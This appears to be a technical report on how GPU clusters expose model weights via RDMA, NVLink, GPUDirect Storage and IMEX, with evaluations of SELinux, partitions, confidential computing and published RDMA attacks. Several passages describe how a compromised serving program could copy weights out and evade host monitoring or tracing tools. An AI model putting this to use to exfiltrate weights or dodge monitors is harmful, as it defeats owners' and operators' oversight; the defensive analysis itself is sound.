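Pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds, about as long as sending the example tensor. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to keep memory pinned after a transfer in case the program uses it again. Communication libraries cache the registrations of pinned memory, so later transfers from the same memory never enter the kernel.

The permission can also cover more than the data the program meant to send. NVIDIA suggests in its manual pinning the whole allocation that contains a buffer, rounded to 64 kilobytes, and deep learning software often divides one large allocation among many tensors. For main memory, Xue, Miao and colleagues (2018), in *RPC Considered Harmful*, recommended registering one large buffer and allocating smaller ones inside it, because registration is slow and cards limit the number of registered buffers. Their system also kept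 the model's parameters at fixed addresses throughout training and gave those addresses to other servers in advance. If software puts weights and gradients in one block and allows remote reads of the block, any machine with the rkey can read both.

NVIDIA's driver withdraws the network card's access to pinned GPU memory when the program frees the memory or exits, but not when SELinux policy changes. To do so, it calls a function in the network card's driver, which waits for current transfers to finish and then removes its references to the memory.

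Administrators can use NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool to see how much GPU memory a server exposes this way. The tool reports how much of the BAR window is in use, including some space the driver reserves for itself, but not which tensors are exposed.

### How the IOMMU and ACS restrict the card

The IOMMU, a unit in the processor, translates the addresses that devices use and blocks access to memory that the kernel has not mapped for the device. It can only check requests that reach it, but a GPU and a network card often share a PCIe switch, which can pass requests directly between them. PCIe Access Control Services (ACS), a feature of these switches, can redirect such requests to the processor for the IOMMU to check.

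The IOMMU identifies devices, not processes or security labels, so it cannot separately confine two programs that share a card unless each has its own virtual card with its own device ID.

For servers without virtual machines, NVIDIA advises against using either protection on this traffic. GPUDirect RDMA requires all devices to use the same addresses, so NVIDIA's GPUDirect manual requires the IOMMU to be off or in pass-through mode, which leaves addresses unchanged. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* tells administrators to disable ACS on PCIe switches, because ACS can redirect the traffic, which can slow it greatly or make the system hang. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* also recommends disabling ACS on servers without virtual machines.

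The slowdown is large. Yan (2024), in *ATS vs IOMMU-regroup*, tested servers with eight H100 GPUs and eight 400-gigabit network cards. Transfers between a GPU and a card on the same PCIe switch ran at about 85 gigabits per second with ACS on and about 390 with it off. On an older server whose firmware enabled ACS by default, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported a rise from 38 to 92 gigabits per second after turning ACS off (*GPUDirect RDMA Bandwidth Bottleneck (~38Gbps) on ASUS WS X299 SAGE/10G*).

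Few operators would give up more than three quarters of their bandwidth for this protection, but without it, a card with compromised firmware could send requests to any GPU memory exposed on the bus, including another process's memory. With the IOMMU in pass-through mode, the card could also read the server's main memory. An intruder who controls only a program gains much less from these settings, because a card with intact firmware still checks memory regions and rkeys.

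### Keeping isolation in virtual machines

Servers that run virtual machines cannot turn ACS off, because they need it to isolate one customer's devices from another's. NVIDIA recommends Address Translation Services (ATS) for these servers. With ATS, the card gets address translations from the IOMMU in advance and caches them. It marks later requests as already translated, so the switch can send them directly to the GPU. In a virtual machine, Yan measured about 85 gigabits per second without ATS and about 390 with it.

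With ATS, the IOMMU checks access when it translates an address instead of on each later request, much as the kernel checks access at setup instead of on each message with RDMA. The switch relies on the card to mark an address as translated only if the IOMMU has translated it. ATS can therefore keep virtual machines apart when the card works correctly, but gives little protection against a card whose firmware an attacker has replaced.

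*Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulties of running this arrangement in a large cloud. On one server model, each PCIe switch had room for only 32 device IDs, which limited GPUDirect RDMA to 32 virtual cards per server. Some servers ran more than 100 containers, so many containers could not use it. On another model, Alibaba could not enable ATS with the IOMMU in pass-through mode, so its engineers turned on full address translation. This kept GPUDirect RDMA fast but slowed the host's TCP traffic. NVIDIA's manual appears to rule out this setting, so its instruction is too strict for servers with ATS.

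Alibaba's replacement, Stellar, records in the card's own table whether an address belongs to a GPU or to main memory, so the card can skip some lookups outside the card. This improves performance but makes isolation depend more heavily on that table.

NVIDIA's Grace processor, used in some newer servers, does not support ATS, according to NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration*. In GB200 and GB300 systems, the ConnectX-8 network card instead has a second PCIe interface, called Data Direct, for GPU transfers. This interface is on a different part of the bus from the card's main one, so an administrator who isolates devices on such a server has to account for both.

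### When the GPU controls the card

In the transfer traced above, a program on the host processor issues the command for the card to send the tensor. With GPU-initiated networking, the GPU issues it instead. NVIDIA reduced the host processor's role in stages. In 2013, GPUDirect RDMA removed it from the data path. In 2016, GPUDirect Async let a GPU start network operations, but the host processor still had to prepare them. In the newest designs, the GPU prepares them too.

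NCCL added such an interface in version 2.28, which Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues (2025), in *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL*, describe. The processor still handles setup. Each process registers a buffer and receives handles that contain the rkeys for every other process's buffer. The software also gives the GPU access to the card's doorbell, a register that tells the card there is new work. After that, a transfer works like this:

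1. A GPU thread writes a work request, including the addresses and the length, into a queue in GPU memory.
2. The thread writes to the doorbell over PCIe.
3. The card reads the request from GPU memory, then reads the data and sends it.
4. The card records completion in memory that the GPU can read.

Mixture-of-experts models benefit most. They send each token (a piece of text) to a few of many sub-networks spread across GPUs, which produces many small transfers whose destinations depend on the text. *NCCL EP* (2026) describes a communication library for these models and lists operations for writing to and reading from a remote GPU's memory. A GPU could therefore read weights from a GPU in another server without either host processor handling the request.

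With this design, the host loses the library call that started each transfer, which monitoring software could have recorded.

NCCL also has a proxy mode, in which the GPU writes a 64-byte description of each transfer to a queue in main memory and a processor thread posts the request to the card. For small messages, Hamidouche and colleagues measured a round trip of 18.0 microseconds in proxy mode and 16.7 in direct mode. Proxy mode would let an operator inspect and log transfers on the host, but it would add 1.3 microseconds to the round trip. That test used only two GPUs, however, and a mixture-of-experts model would put far more load on the proxy thread.

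Proxy mode is also a weak security control. The proxy thread belongs to the program it would monitor, and an environment variable selects the mode. An intruder who controls the program could disable the logging or switch to direct mode.

### Watching the GPU's doorbell

*SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) describes a profiling tool that observes individual transfers in direct mode. The tool gives the GPU a page of main memory in place of the card's doorbell. When the GPU writes to this page, a processor thread records the time and forwards the write to the real doorbell. The tool can also copy the work requests out of GPU memory, which reveals each transfer's type, size, remote address and rkey.

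On a server whose four A100 GPUs shared one network card, forwarding alone added 2 to 4 per cent to the latency of each operation. Reading the requests as well raised the added latency to between 22 and 46 per cent. Baydamirli and Unat chose this setup as a worst case, because servers with more network cards would spread the load.

In its current form, SigmaTrace could not stop a theft. It forwards most doorbell writes before reading the matching requests, and it intercepts library calls inside the program, so a compromised program could bypass it. To enforce a rule, the kernel would have to withhold the real doorbell from the program, and a trusted component would have to read every request before forwarding the matching doorbell write. The overhead would exceed the measured figures, because SigmaTrace saves time by reading requests in batches.

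The tool also showed that legitimate traffic can be uneven. When Baydamirli and Unat served the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 on 16 GPUs in four servers, using ordinary transfers started by the processor, the amount of data each server sent varied by a factor of 2.13. An alarm that compares servers by volume would have to tolerate differences this large, so it could miss a slow theft of data.

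### Which file checks survive GPUDirect Storage?

Weights usually reach a GPU from a file. Normally the kernel reads the file into main memory, and the program copies the data to the GPU. GPUDirect Storage transfers data directly between storage and GPU memory, without the intermediate copy in main memory.

In the standard path, the program opens the file with a system call, so the kernel checks the file's permissions and SELinux label as usual. If the open succeeds, the program passes the open file to NVIDIA's cuFile library. For each read, the library calls NVIDIA's storage driver in the kernel, and the file system works out which blocks of the drive hold the data.

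SELinux can recheck permission on each ordinary read through the file_permission hook. With GPUDirect Storage, the recheck happens only if the storage driver's read path calls the same hook. An administrator who wants to revoke a program's access to weights it already has open should test whether the installed version does this.

Some storage systems bypass the kernel's file system, which also removes the check made when a file is opened. In *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload*, Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) moved the client software for the DAOS storage system onto a DPU. A control service handles authentication and file names, and RDMA carries the data. The host's kernel does not open the stored files, so SELinux on the host has no file label to check, and the storage system has to decide who may read the weights.

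Zhu and colleagues also outline, but have not built, an extension that would connect storage directly to GPU memory. The program would register a GPU buffer and send its address and rkey to the storage server. The server would write into the buffer to load a file and could read from it to save one. It would keep access to the buffer for as long as the registration lasted.

A GPU can also issue storage commands itself. In BaM, a research system from 2022, GPU threads write commands into an NVMe solid-state drive's queues and ring the drive's doorbell. The kernel helps create the queues but is not involved in the reads. The commands contain block numbers instead of file names, and the drive has no record of which file a block belongs to or what label the file has.

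A program with such a queue could read any block on the drive, including parts of a weight file that SELinux would not let it open. An administrator can prevent this by keeping the weights on a separate drive, or by encrypting them with a key the program does not have. SELinux can still control which programs may open the device file used to create the queues.

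## What controls direct transfers between accelerators?

GPUs in the same server or rack can read and write each other's memory over NVIDIA's NVLink. An administrator can control which GPUs reach each other and, on newer racks, which users may share memory between servers. The program that owns the memory specifies what to share. Once the memory is shared, the GPUs exchange data without making a system call, using a network card or checking any SELinux label.

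A large model's weights don't fit in one GPU, so software splits them across several, which must exchange intermediate results over these links as they process each piece of text. An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, 18 times as much as a 400-gigabit network card. At that speed, the 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would reach another GPU in about a sixth of a second.

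An NVLink network covers one rack, or two in some designs, so an intruder who copies weights over it still needs another way out. Even if SELinux blocks the serving program from using the network card, a GPU in a neighbouring server could read the weights, and a program there could send them out if that server has looser rules.

### Sharing memory inside a server

In an eight-GPU server such as NVIDIA's HGX H100, every GPU connects to four NVSwitch chips, which carry memory requests between the GPUs. A process that uses several GPUs can ask NVIDIA's driver to give one GPU direct access to another's memory. If two processes want to share memory, they need a handle:

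1. The first process asks the driver for a handle to a block of its GPU memory.
2. It passes the handle to the second process, for example through a local socket.
3. The second process gives the handle to the driver, which maps the block into that process's GPU address space.
4. Code on the second GPU reads and writes the block with ordinary load and store instructions.

The kernel takes part in the first three steps. In the fourth, the GPU's memory hardware looks up the address in its page table, finds that it belongs to another GPU, and sends the request over NVLink.

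The handle can be a file descriptor or a short string of bytes. If it is a descriptor, SELinux can check whether the second process may use it, as with dma-buf. SELinux can't distinguish a string of bytes from other data, so the first process can send it over any channel that the policy allows.

The GPU's page table determines whether a request sent over NVLink can go ahead, much as a processor's page table does for a memory-mapped file. NVLink hardware divides these requests into packets, but the packets have no IP addresses or UDP ports and never pass through the kernel's network code, so host firewalls, network cards and Ethernet switches have nothing to match their rules against.

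### Sharing memory across a rack

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack extends NVLink to 72 GPUs. It has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs, and nine switch trays. The compute trays do not share an operating system, so the driver on one cannot look up memory on another.

NVIDIA's Import/Export Service (IMEX), a privileged program that runs on every participating server, connects them. NVIDIA's IMEX guide describes the process:

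1. A process allocates GPU memory and obtains a handle. The driver gives the memory a fabric address, which other GPUs on the NVLink network can use.
2. The process sends the handle to a process on another server, usually through a communication library such as NCCL.
3. The second process asks its own driver to import the memory.
4. The IMEX service on the second server obtains the mapping from the first server over TCP/IP.
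5. The second server's driver maps the fabric address into the importing process's address space.
6. The second GPU reads or writes the memory over NVLink.

An operator can use a host firewall to monitor the fourth step and stop IMEX services on unrelated servers from contacting each other. The weights move in the sixth step, where the firewall cannot detect them. As with RDMA, the audit log can show that a process sent a request to the GPU driver, but not which memory the process exported.

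### GPU device files and containers

File permissions and SELinux labels control access to a GPU's device file, such as /dev/nvidia0, just as they do for an RDMA card. The software that starts a container normally gives it only the device files for its assigned GPUs. An administrator can therefore block a log collector from using any GPU, or limit a serving program to four of a server's eight.

SELinux's reference policy gives all of NVIDIA's device files the same type, so an administrator who wants different rules for different GPUs has to define new types. Even then, each rule covers a whole GPU, so it cannot let a program share its intermediate results while stopping it from sharing weights. The rules also have no effect on GPUs in other servers.

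NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one GPU into several smaller ones with separate memory. According to NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide, turning on MIG also turns off the GPU's access to other GPUs over NVLink. MIG therefore suits small models that fit in part of a GPU, but not models split across several GPUs, which need that access.

### Partitions in the NVLink switches

Fabric Manager is the privileged program that configures NVLink connections. It can divide GPUs into partitions, and a GPU can access memory over NVLink only within its own partition.

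Inside a server, partitions mainly separate different customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA supports three arrangements. In the first, each virtual machine receives its own GPUs and switches, and the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) blocks the links that lead elsewhere. In the second, which NVIDIA recommends, customers' machines receive only GPUs, and a trusted "service" virtual machine controls all the switches. In the third, which is for virtual GPUs, the host controls the switches.

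Under the recommended arrangement, the hypervisor asks Fabric Manager to activate a partition of one, two, four or eight GPUs before starting a customer's machine. Fabric Manager then programs the switches to block the partition's access to all other GPUs. Because the rules are in the switch hardware, active partitions keep working if the service machine crashes, but the operator cannot create or remove partitions until the service machine restarts.

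The service machine is still not fully separate from the machines it controls. On H100 and later servers, GPUs in customers' machines request configuration by sending special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager. Fabric Manager therefore has to handle messages from machines the operator does not trust, and a flaw in the code that handles them could put the partitions at risk.

NVIDIA also supplies a tool, nvswitch-audit, that lists which GPUs can reach each other by reading the switches' routing tables instead of relying on Fabric Manager's records. NVIDIA recommends running it whenever a partition starts or ends. The tool does not work on servers with the newer B200 and B300 GPUs.

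Partitions in a rack follow the same principle. A GPU belongs to one partition at a time, and a partition can be as small as one GPU. The administrator creates partitions through the switch's command line or a management interface, and GPU users do not need access to either. However, NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* notes that a GB200 NVL72 rack starts with one partition containing all 72 GPUs. NVIDIA considers this suitable in most cases, unless a workload has strong security requirements.

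Protecting model weights is a good reason to turn off the default partition. According to NVIDIA's partition guide for these racks (2025), an administrator can do this, and no GPUs can then reach each other over NVLink until someone creates a partition for them. An operator could put the serving GPUs in one partition and experimental jobs in another. However, NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running work and advises operators to set aside a maintenance window.

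The guide also describes two ways to define membership, by the GPUs' unique identifiers or by their positions in the rack. If membership is defined by position, a replacement tray automatically joins the partition of the tray it replaces. This makes repairs easier, but anyone who can swap a tray can put their own hardware into the partition. Using identifiers avoids this but requires an extra step after each repair.

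Extended GPU Memory, which lets a GPU use part of the main memory attached to its CPU, can bypass the partitions. In a GB200 tray, two GPUs share each CPU and can both reach this memory, even if they belong to different partitions or virtual machines. NVIDIA recommends turning the feature off when a partition contains only part of a tray. Otherwise, a path could remain between two customers even if the switches are set up correctly.

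### IMEX domains and channels

IMEX adds finer control within a partition. Its configuration file lists the servers that form an IMEX domain and may share GPU memory. NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* describes channels that separate users within the domain. Each channel is a device file, such as /dev/nvidia-caps-imex-channels/channel1, and processes on different servers can share memory only if they use the same channel.

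The driver creates no channels by default, and programs that need one fail with a permission error. The administrator creates a channel for each user and gives that user access to it on every server where the user's jobs run. Channels disappear when a server restarts and have to be created again.

The driver uses the lowest-numbered channel that a user can open. If an administrator gives channel 1 to one user and channel 2 to another but leaves channel 0 open to everyone, both users will use channel 0 and won't be isolated from each other. The administrator can fix this mistake by deleting channel 0 or removing the users' access to it.

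NVIDIA's instructions cover ordinary file permissions and cgroups. Channels are device files, so SELinux can control them too. An administrator could give the serving program's channel its own type and allow only that program to open it. This would separate two programs that run under the same user account, which file permissions cannot do. The channel would need the same label after every restart, and the administrator should test that the driver handles a refusal correctly.

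Large clusters usually leave this work to a job scheduler, such as Slurm, which is common in research clusters. NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management* recommends running a separate IMEX service for each Slurm job. Slurm also has a plugin that isolates jobs on the same NVLink network from each other by managing channels.

Kubernetes can give each container an IMEX channel. In one mode, the server's own IMEX service handles all the jobs. According to the Kubernetes driver documentation, every group of containers on the same IMEX domain shares channel 0 by default in this mode. Operators who use it have to put sensitive jobs in different IMEX domains to separate them.

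| Control | Who sets it | Smallest unit it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| GPU device file | Server administrator or container software | A process's access to one GPU |
| Partition in a server | Hypervisor operator, through Fabric Manager | One GPU |
| Partition in a rack | Rack administrator, through the switches | One GPU |
| IMEX domain | Cluster administrator or job scheduler | One server |
| IMEX channel | Cluster administrator or job scheduler | One user or container on a server |
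| Sharing handle | The program that owns the memory | One block of memory |

Only the handle can separate weights from other data, and the program that holds the weights creates that handle. An intruder who controls the program can export the weights to any GPU that the other controls allow it to reach. The best protection is to ensure that every GPU the program can reach belongs to a job entitled to the weights.

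Withdrawing permission is also harder than on InfiniBand, where SELinux can disable a queue pair after a policy change. Linux checks a channel's permissions and label when a process opens it, so a later change does not by itself unmap memory that another GPU has already mapped. An operator can kill the processes or remove a GPU from the partition, but both interrupt the service.

### How UALink compares

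UALink is an open standard for the same kind of link, from a consortium that includes AMD, Intel, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Version 1.0, published in April 2025, lets up to 1,024 accelerators read and write each other's memory through switches. An operator can divide the accelerators into virtual pods, whose members can reach only each other. Like NVLink partitions, these pods are coarse because they consist of whole accelerators.

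The specification also defines a security layer, UALinkSec, which encrypts and authenticates the requests and responses between accelerators. UALink has included encryption since its first version, whereas NVIDIA built it into NVLink's hardware only with Blackwell. Outside researchers can also examine an open specification more easily than a proprietary one. But UALink requests contain no SELinux label either, so an accelerator cannot use one to decide whether a program should have particular data.

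### What confidential computing adds on these links

Partitions and channels protect weights from other users, but the operator can reconfigure those partitions and channels. Confidential computing protects a program and its data from the operator. The processor isolates a virtual machine from the hypervisor, and the protected area also includes the GPU.

In attestation, a remote service verifies signed evidence about the hardware and software before the model's owner sends any secrets. The owner can then release the key that decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each GPU signs its evidence with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture.

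How far this protection extends to NVLink depends on the GPU generation. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, NVLink lies outside the protected area. One of the GPU's copy engines (circuits that move blocks of data) must encrypt data before it crosses the link, and the receiving GPU must decrypt it. NVIDIA acknowledges that this adds delay and restricts how programs can transfer data.

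Hopper therefore has a second mode, Protected PCIe, which treats NVLink as trusted and sends data over it unencrypted. All eight GPUs and four switches in a server must belong to one confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA includes the switches in attestation. This keeps other customers off the links but does not protect against someone with physical access. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed that a physical attack could expose the data, but added that equipment to decode NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary.

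Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink itself, but software support came later. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) listed confidential computing on the B200 only for single GPUs. It now lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with NVLink encryption. An operator should therefore check that the installed software uses the encryption hardware.

| Hardware and mode | Data on NVLink | Largest protected group |
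|---|---|---|
| Hopper, confidential computing mode | Copy engines encrypt it | One GPU |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Plain text | Eight GPUs in one server |
| Blackwell, HGX B200 and B300 | NVLink hardware encrypts it | Eight GPUs in one server |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVLink hardware encrypts it | 72 GPUs in one rack |

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and VentureBeat describes it as the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. Operators of the earlier GB200 racks have to rely on partitions and IMEX to protect weights that move between trays.

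On recent hardware, speed is a weaker reason to avoid confidential computing than it used to be. NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs at seven load levels and two input lengths. Turning on confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, with an average of about 3.9 per cent across the 14 tests. NVIDIA ran these tests itself, on one model, after working on the serving software to reduce the slowdown, so other workloads could lose more.

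Confidential computing does not stop a compromised serving program inside the protected machine from reading the weights and sending them out. The protection also ends at the edge of the NVLink network, so traffic between racks needs its own encryption. The GPU's main memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), holds the weights unencrypted because encrypting every read would slow the GPU too much.

### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

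Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, propose a way to make that plain text harder to use. They assume that the model's owner controls the serving software but rents the hardware, and they consider attackers in three positions:

- another customer's virtual machine, or a server that takes no part in serving the model, which reaches GPU memory through the management network or spare capacity on the PCIe bus
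- another customer's GPU on the same NVLink network
- a person with physical access, who attaches equipment to the bus or the GPU's memory

In all three positions, the attacker obtains raw bytes without a record of which part of the model they belong to. This is normally a small obstacle, because serving software places weights in large contiguous blocks, in layer order, and leaves them there for as long as the service runs. An attacker can use this regularity to reassemble the model.

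Jain and colleagues say confidential computing adds 10 to 20 per cent to delay, and argue that this is why most serving runs without it. The range comes from earlier studies, and NVIDIA's B300 measurements are well below it. Jain and colleagues' point about unencrypted memory applies regardless of speed, even where confidential computing is on.

CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order, scatters each layer across GPU memory in 2 MB pages, and fills spare PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over the bus. The serving program keeps a map of the pages, so its calculations do not change. The operator can reshuffle the pages while the service runs.

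The first test used an existing technique for copying GPU memory. In about eight hours, the researchers could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model stored in the normal layout, but not even 64 megabytes of one protected by CloakLM. They tried different orders of the memory pages until the model gave a known correct answer. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, far too many to try.

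This result shows that CloakLM defeats a search through page orders. It is weaker evidence that CloakLM would stop an attacker who sorts the pages by their contents. If the owner adapted a public model, for example, many pages might still resemble the public weights closely enough to reveal where they belong.

The second test considered an attacker listening on the PCIe bus. Jain and colleagues lacked the equipment to do this, so they recorded transfers in software and simulated what the attacker would see. With the normal layout, the simulated attacker recovered a small two-class image classifier exactly. Shuffling the layers cut the accuracy of the attacker's copy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

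CloakLM's page shuffling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow the model's answers afterwards. The extra PCIe traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, but it also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

Neither test covered an attacker on NVLink. The experiments used L40S GPUs, which have no NVLink connection, and the study that Jain and colleagues cite for such an attacker is about RDMA. The defence should also work against a neighbouring GPU that could read raw memory, because that GPU would get the same scrambled pages, but evidence that it can get past a correctly configured partition is missing.

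Jain and colleagues intend CloakLM to make rebuilding a stolen model cost more than training a new one, not to make theft impossible. They exclude attackers who control the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, and anyone who can read the page map. They leave training for later work. A compromised serving program can read the weights in their proper order, so CloakLM adds no protection against the intruder that MAC is meant to contain.

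Neither scrambling nor encryption hides all signs of activity on a shared link. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), cited by Jain and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues measured delays in another GPU's cache over NVLink. They used the delays to identify which program was running and to estimate the size of a layer in a small neural network. Such measurements reveal facts about a model but not its weights. Putting different customers' GPUs in separate partitions removes the access this method needs.

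## Which weaknesses have been shown in RDMA's own protections?

Researchers have bypassed most of the checks that an RDMA card makes on incoming requests. They have accessed other programs' memory, altered data on remote disks without permission, and cut or slowed other users' connections. Operators can block several of these attacks with features they already have. Two faults are harder to fix because they are part of the InfiniBand and RoCE packet format. Packets contain no proof of who sent them, and they omit the sender's queue pair number.

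Because the kernel takes no part in the transfers, no SELinux rule or host firewall can catch a request that the card wrongly accepts.

### What RFC 5042 anticipated

*Direct Data Placement Protocol (DDP) / Remote Direct Memory Access Protocol (RDMAP) Security* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007) described many of these problems long before the experiments below. RFC 5042, as it is usually called, is an internet standard for the protocols behind iWARP, which carries RDMA over TCP.

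RFC 5042 treats ordinary programs as untrusted. A program may send and receive data directly through the card, but any request that could affect other programs must go through a trusted intermediary, which on Linux is the kernel and the card's driver. The intermediary must also stop a program from exposing memory it has no authority to expose.

This rule does little against a compromised serving program, which has authority over the copy of the weights that it has loaded.

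Pinkerton and Deleganes group attacks by the attacker's position:

- An attacker on the network can impersonate a machine, take over a connection, or read and alter data in transit. A secure channel between the two machines can prevent this.
- A remote program can use a memory key on the wrong connection, read a buffer after the transfer has finished, or use a valid key to read data that the owner didn't mean to share. It can also use up the card's resources.
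- A program on the same machine can attack the queues and tables that it shares with other programs.

The standard also warns against sharing some resources between connections unless their owners trust each other. Programs in one training job can usually meet this condition, but programs that belong to different users of a cluster cannot.

In RFC 5042, Pinkerton and Deleganes expected an implementation with all their defences to be no more vulnerable than the TCP connection beneath it. Their model drew partly on InfiniBand, but the RFC did not bind the makers of the InfiniBand and RoCE cards that researchers later tested.

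### Ten vulnerabilities in InfiniBand and RoCE

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined the design of InfiniBand-based protocols and the cards that implement them, including some from Mellanox and Broadcom. In a talk to the OpenFabrics Alliance, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks, four kinds of attacker and eight mitigations.

Xing and colleagues describe four attackers. The first is an ordinary user on another machine who can run RDMA programs and connect to the victim's server. The second has administrator rights on another machine and can fabricate packets. The third controls part of the network. The fourth has compromised a program that already has legitimate RDMA access.

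Taranov and Rothenberger's *ReDMArk* project page lists the ten vulnerabilities, which fall into four groups by cause.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable identifiers | Rkeys have too little randomness; the rkey generator starts from the same state each time; all protection domains share one generator; memory regions have consecutive addresses; queue pair numbers rise in order; connections start from a fixed packet sequence number | Card makers for rkeys and queue pair numbers; software developers for addresses and sequence numbers |
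| No authentication or encryption | Packets contain no proof of their origin, and anyone on their path can read them | Standards bodies and card makers |
| Access that is too broad | Programs put all queue pairs in one protection domain; implicit on-demand paging can expose a program's whole address space | Software developers |
| No record of access | Servers have little means of detecting an attack | Card makers and network operators |

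The guessable identifiers are a weakness because the card treats them as credentials. If rkeys follow a pattern, an attacker who receives one legitimately can predict others. According to Xing and colleagues, address randomisation, which operating systems use to make memory locations hard to guess, does not protect memory that a program exposes through RDMA.

To add packets to someone else's connection, an attacker also needs the current packet sequence number. This number has only 24 bits in RDMA, and many open-source programs always start it from the same value. TCP's equivalent has 32 bits, and the operating system chooses a random starting value. Even with a random start in RDMA, a Mellanox card can send a packet for every possible value in 10 seconds, and a Broadcom card can do so in 23 seconds.

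The packet's checksum detects accidental damage but does not prevent forgery. Its algorithm is public and uses no secret, so an attacker can compute a correct checksum for a forged packet.

### How one protection domain exposes the weights

Suppose a server registers model weights so that other serving machines can read them. It also accepts RDMA connections from a less trusted program that supplies input data. The administrator expects this program to use only its own buffer.

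If the server software puts both connections in one protection domain, the card will accept either connection's requests for any region in that domain. The data program still needs the rkey and address of the weights, but it may be able to guess them. It could then copy the weights if the region allows remote reads, or change them if it allows remote writes.

Developers can prevent this with existing card features. If the data program had its own protection domain, the card would reject the program's request even with the correct rkey. A memory window would narrow access further.

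Rothenberger and colleagues found that many open-source RDMA systems had only one protection domain. Xing and colleagues examined 13 publicly available systems and found that none used memory windows. Many of these were research systems, so the finding may not apply to commercial serving software. Operators should still check how their own software groups connections into protection domains, because SELinux policy does not show this.

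The drawback of separate protection domains is that a server must register a buffer twice to share it across two of them, because each memory region belongs to only one domain. For weights, a practical compromise is one domain for all the machines entitled to them and another for all other machines.

Random rkeys would add a second barrier, because an attacker would have to guess a 32-bit value from about 4.3 billion possibilities. A wrong guess normally puts the queue pair into an error state, and restoring it takes milliseconds. At one guess per millisecond, trying every value over a single connection would take about 50 days, and an operator would have time to notice the repeated errors. An attacker with many connections could search faster.

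### Six attacks and their remedies

The table lists the attacks that Rothenberger and colleagues implemented.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What it breaks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add packets to another client's connection | Administrator rights on another machine | Integrity | Authenticated packets |
| Force another client's connection into an error state | Administrator rights on another machine | Availability | Authenticated packets |
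| Reach another client's memory | A program that may connect to the server | Secrecy and integrity | Separate protection domains, memory windows and random rkeys |
| Use up the card's queue pairs | A program that may connect to the server | Availability | A limit on connections per client |
| Overload the card with requests | A program that may connect to the server | Availability | Separate card resources for each user |
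| Use RDMA to support another attack, such as secretly sending out data | Control of a program with RDMA access | Secrecy | Strict setup permissions and monitoring in the network |

The last attack most resembles a compromised serving program stealing a checkpoint. The intruder doesn't have to guess anything, because the program already has the memory, the rkey and the connection. Better rkeys wouldn't prevent the attack, because the card is working as designed.

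The eight mitigations are meant for existing RDMA networks and include ways to randomise identifiers. Randomised identifiers are harder to guess, but they still travel in plain text, so stopping an attacker who can read the traffic requires encryption.

There is little sign that card makers have made the identifiers harder to predict. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 31 cards from Mellanox and Broadcom, covering five models, all of which still assigned queue pair numbers in order from a fixed starting point. Some developers of RDMA software now treat random keys as a security feature. A proposed patch, *examples/vhost_user_rdma* (xiongweimin, 2025), includes them in a software RDMA device, but this does not change how any physical card works.

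Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a valid rkey and address still let a remote party read or write memory without any higher-level authentication. They suggest short-lived, narrowly scoped rkeys managed by a DPU.

### How a local user can imitate the kernel

The packet injection in *ReDMArk* required administrator rights. A year later, Taranov and colleagues showed that an ordinary user on a shared machine could also inject packets, even into the kernel's connections.

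Linux prevents this for TCP by keeping each process's sockets separate and not letting ordinary users create the "raw" sockets needed to forge packets. RDMA cards offer no raw endpoint, so engineers had believed that nobody could forge native InfiniBand packets. Taranov and colleagues found that two design faults made it possible to forge them with an ordinary queue pair.

The first fault is in connection setup, where a program can create a queue pair and enter the details of any remote peer without that peer's agreement. None of the tested cards checked whether another queue pair on the same machine was already connected to the same destination.

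The second fault is in the packet format. On a reliable connection, the receiving card receives the sender's queue pair number during setup, so later packets omit it. The card identifies the connection by the sender's network address and the destination queue pair number. Two users who share a card have the same network address, so the receiving card can't distinguish their packets if both their queue pairs point to the same destination.

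Either fault would be much less serious without the other. If cards rejected duplicates, only one local queue pair could send to each destination, so the lack of a sender's number in packets would rarely matter. If packets did include that number, the receiver could reject the duplicate's traffic.

The sequence number did not prevent the attack, because one Mellanox card using many queue pairs at once tried every possible value in 1.6 seconds. The method worked on both InfiniBand and RoCE.

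The attacker needs an account on one of the two machines and permission to use the same physical card as the victim. The attack does not apply if each user has a separate virtual card. Taranov and colleagues say that sharing a card without this separation is common in private clusters.

SELinux can help here because the attacker must first create a queue pair. On InfiniBand, an administrator can protect the kernel's storage connections by giving them a separate partition that no user program may access. On RoCE, the administrator has to deny the user program access to the card or give the program a virtual card.

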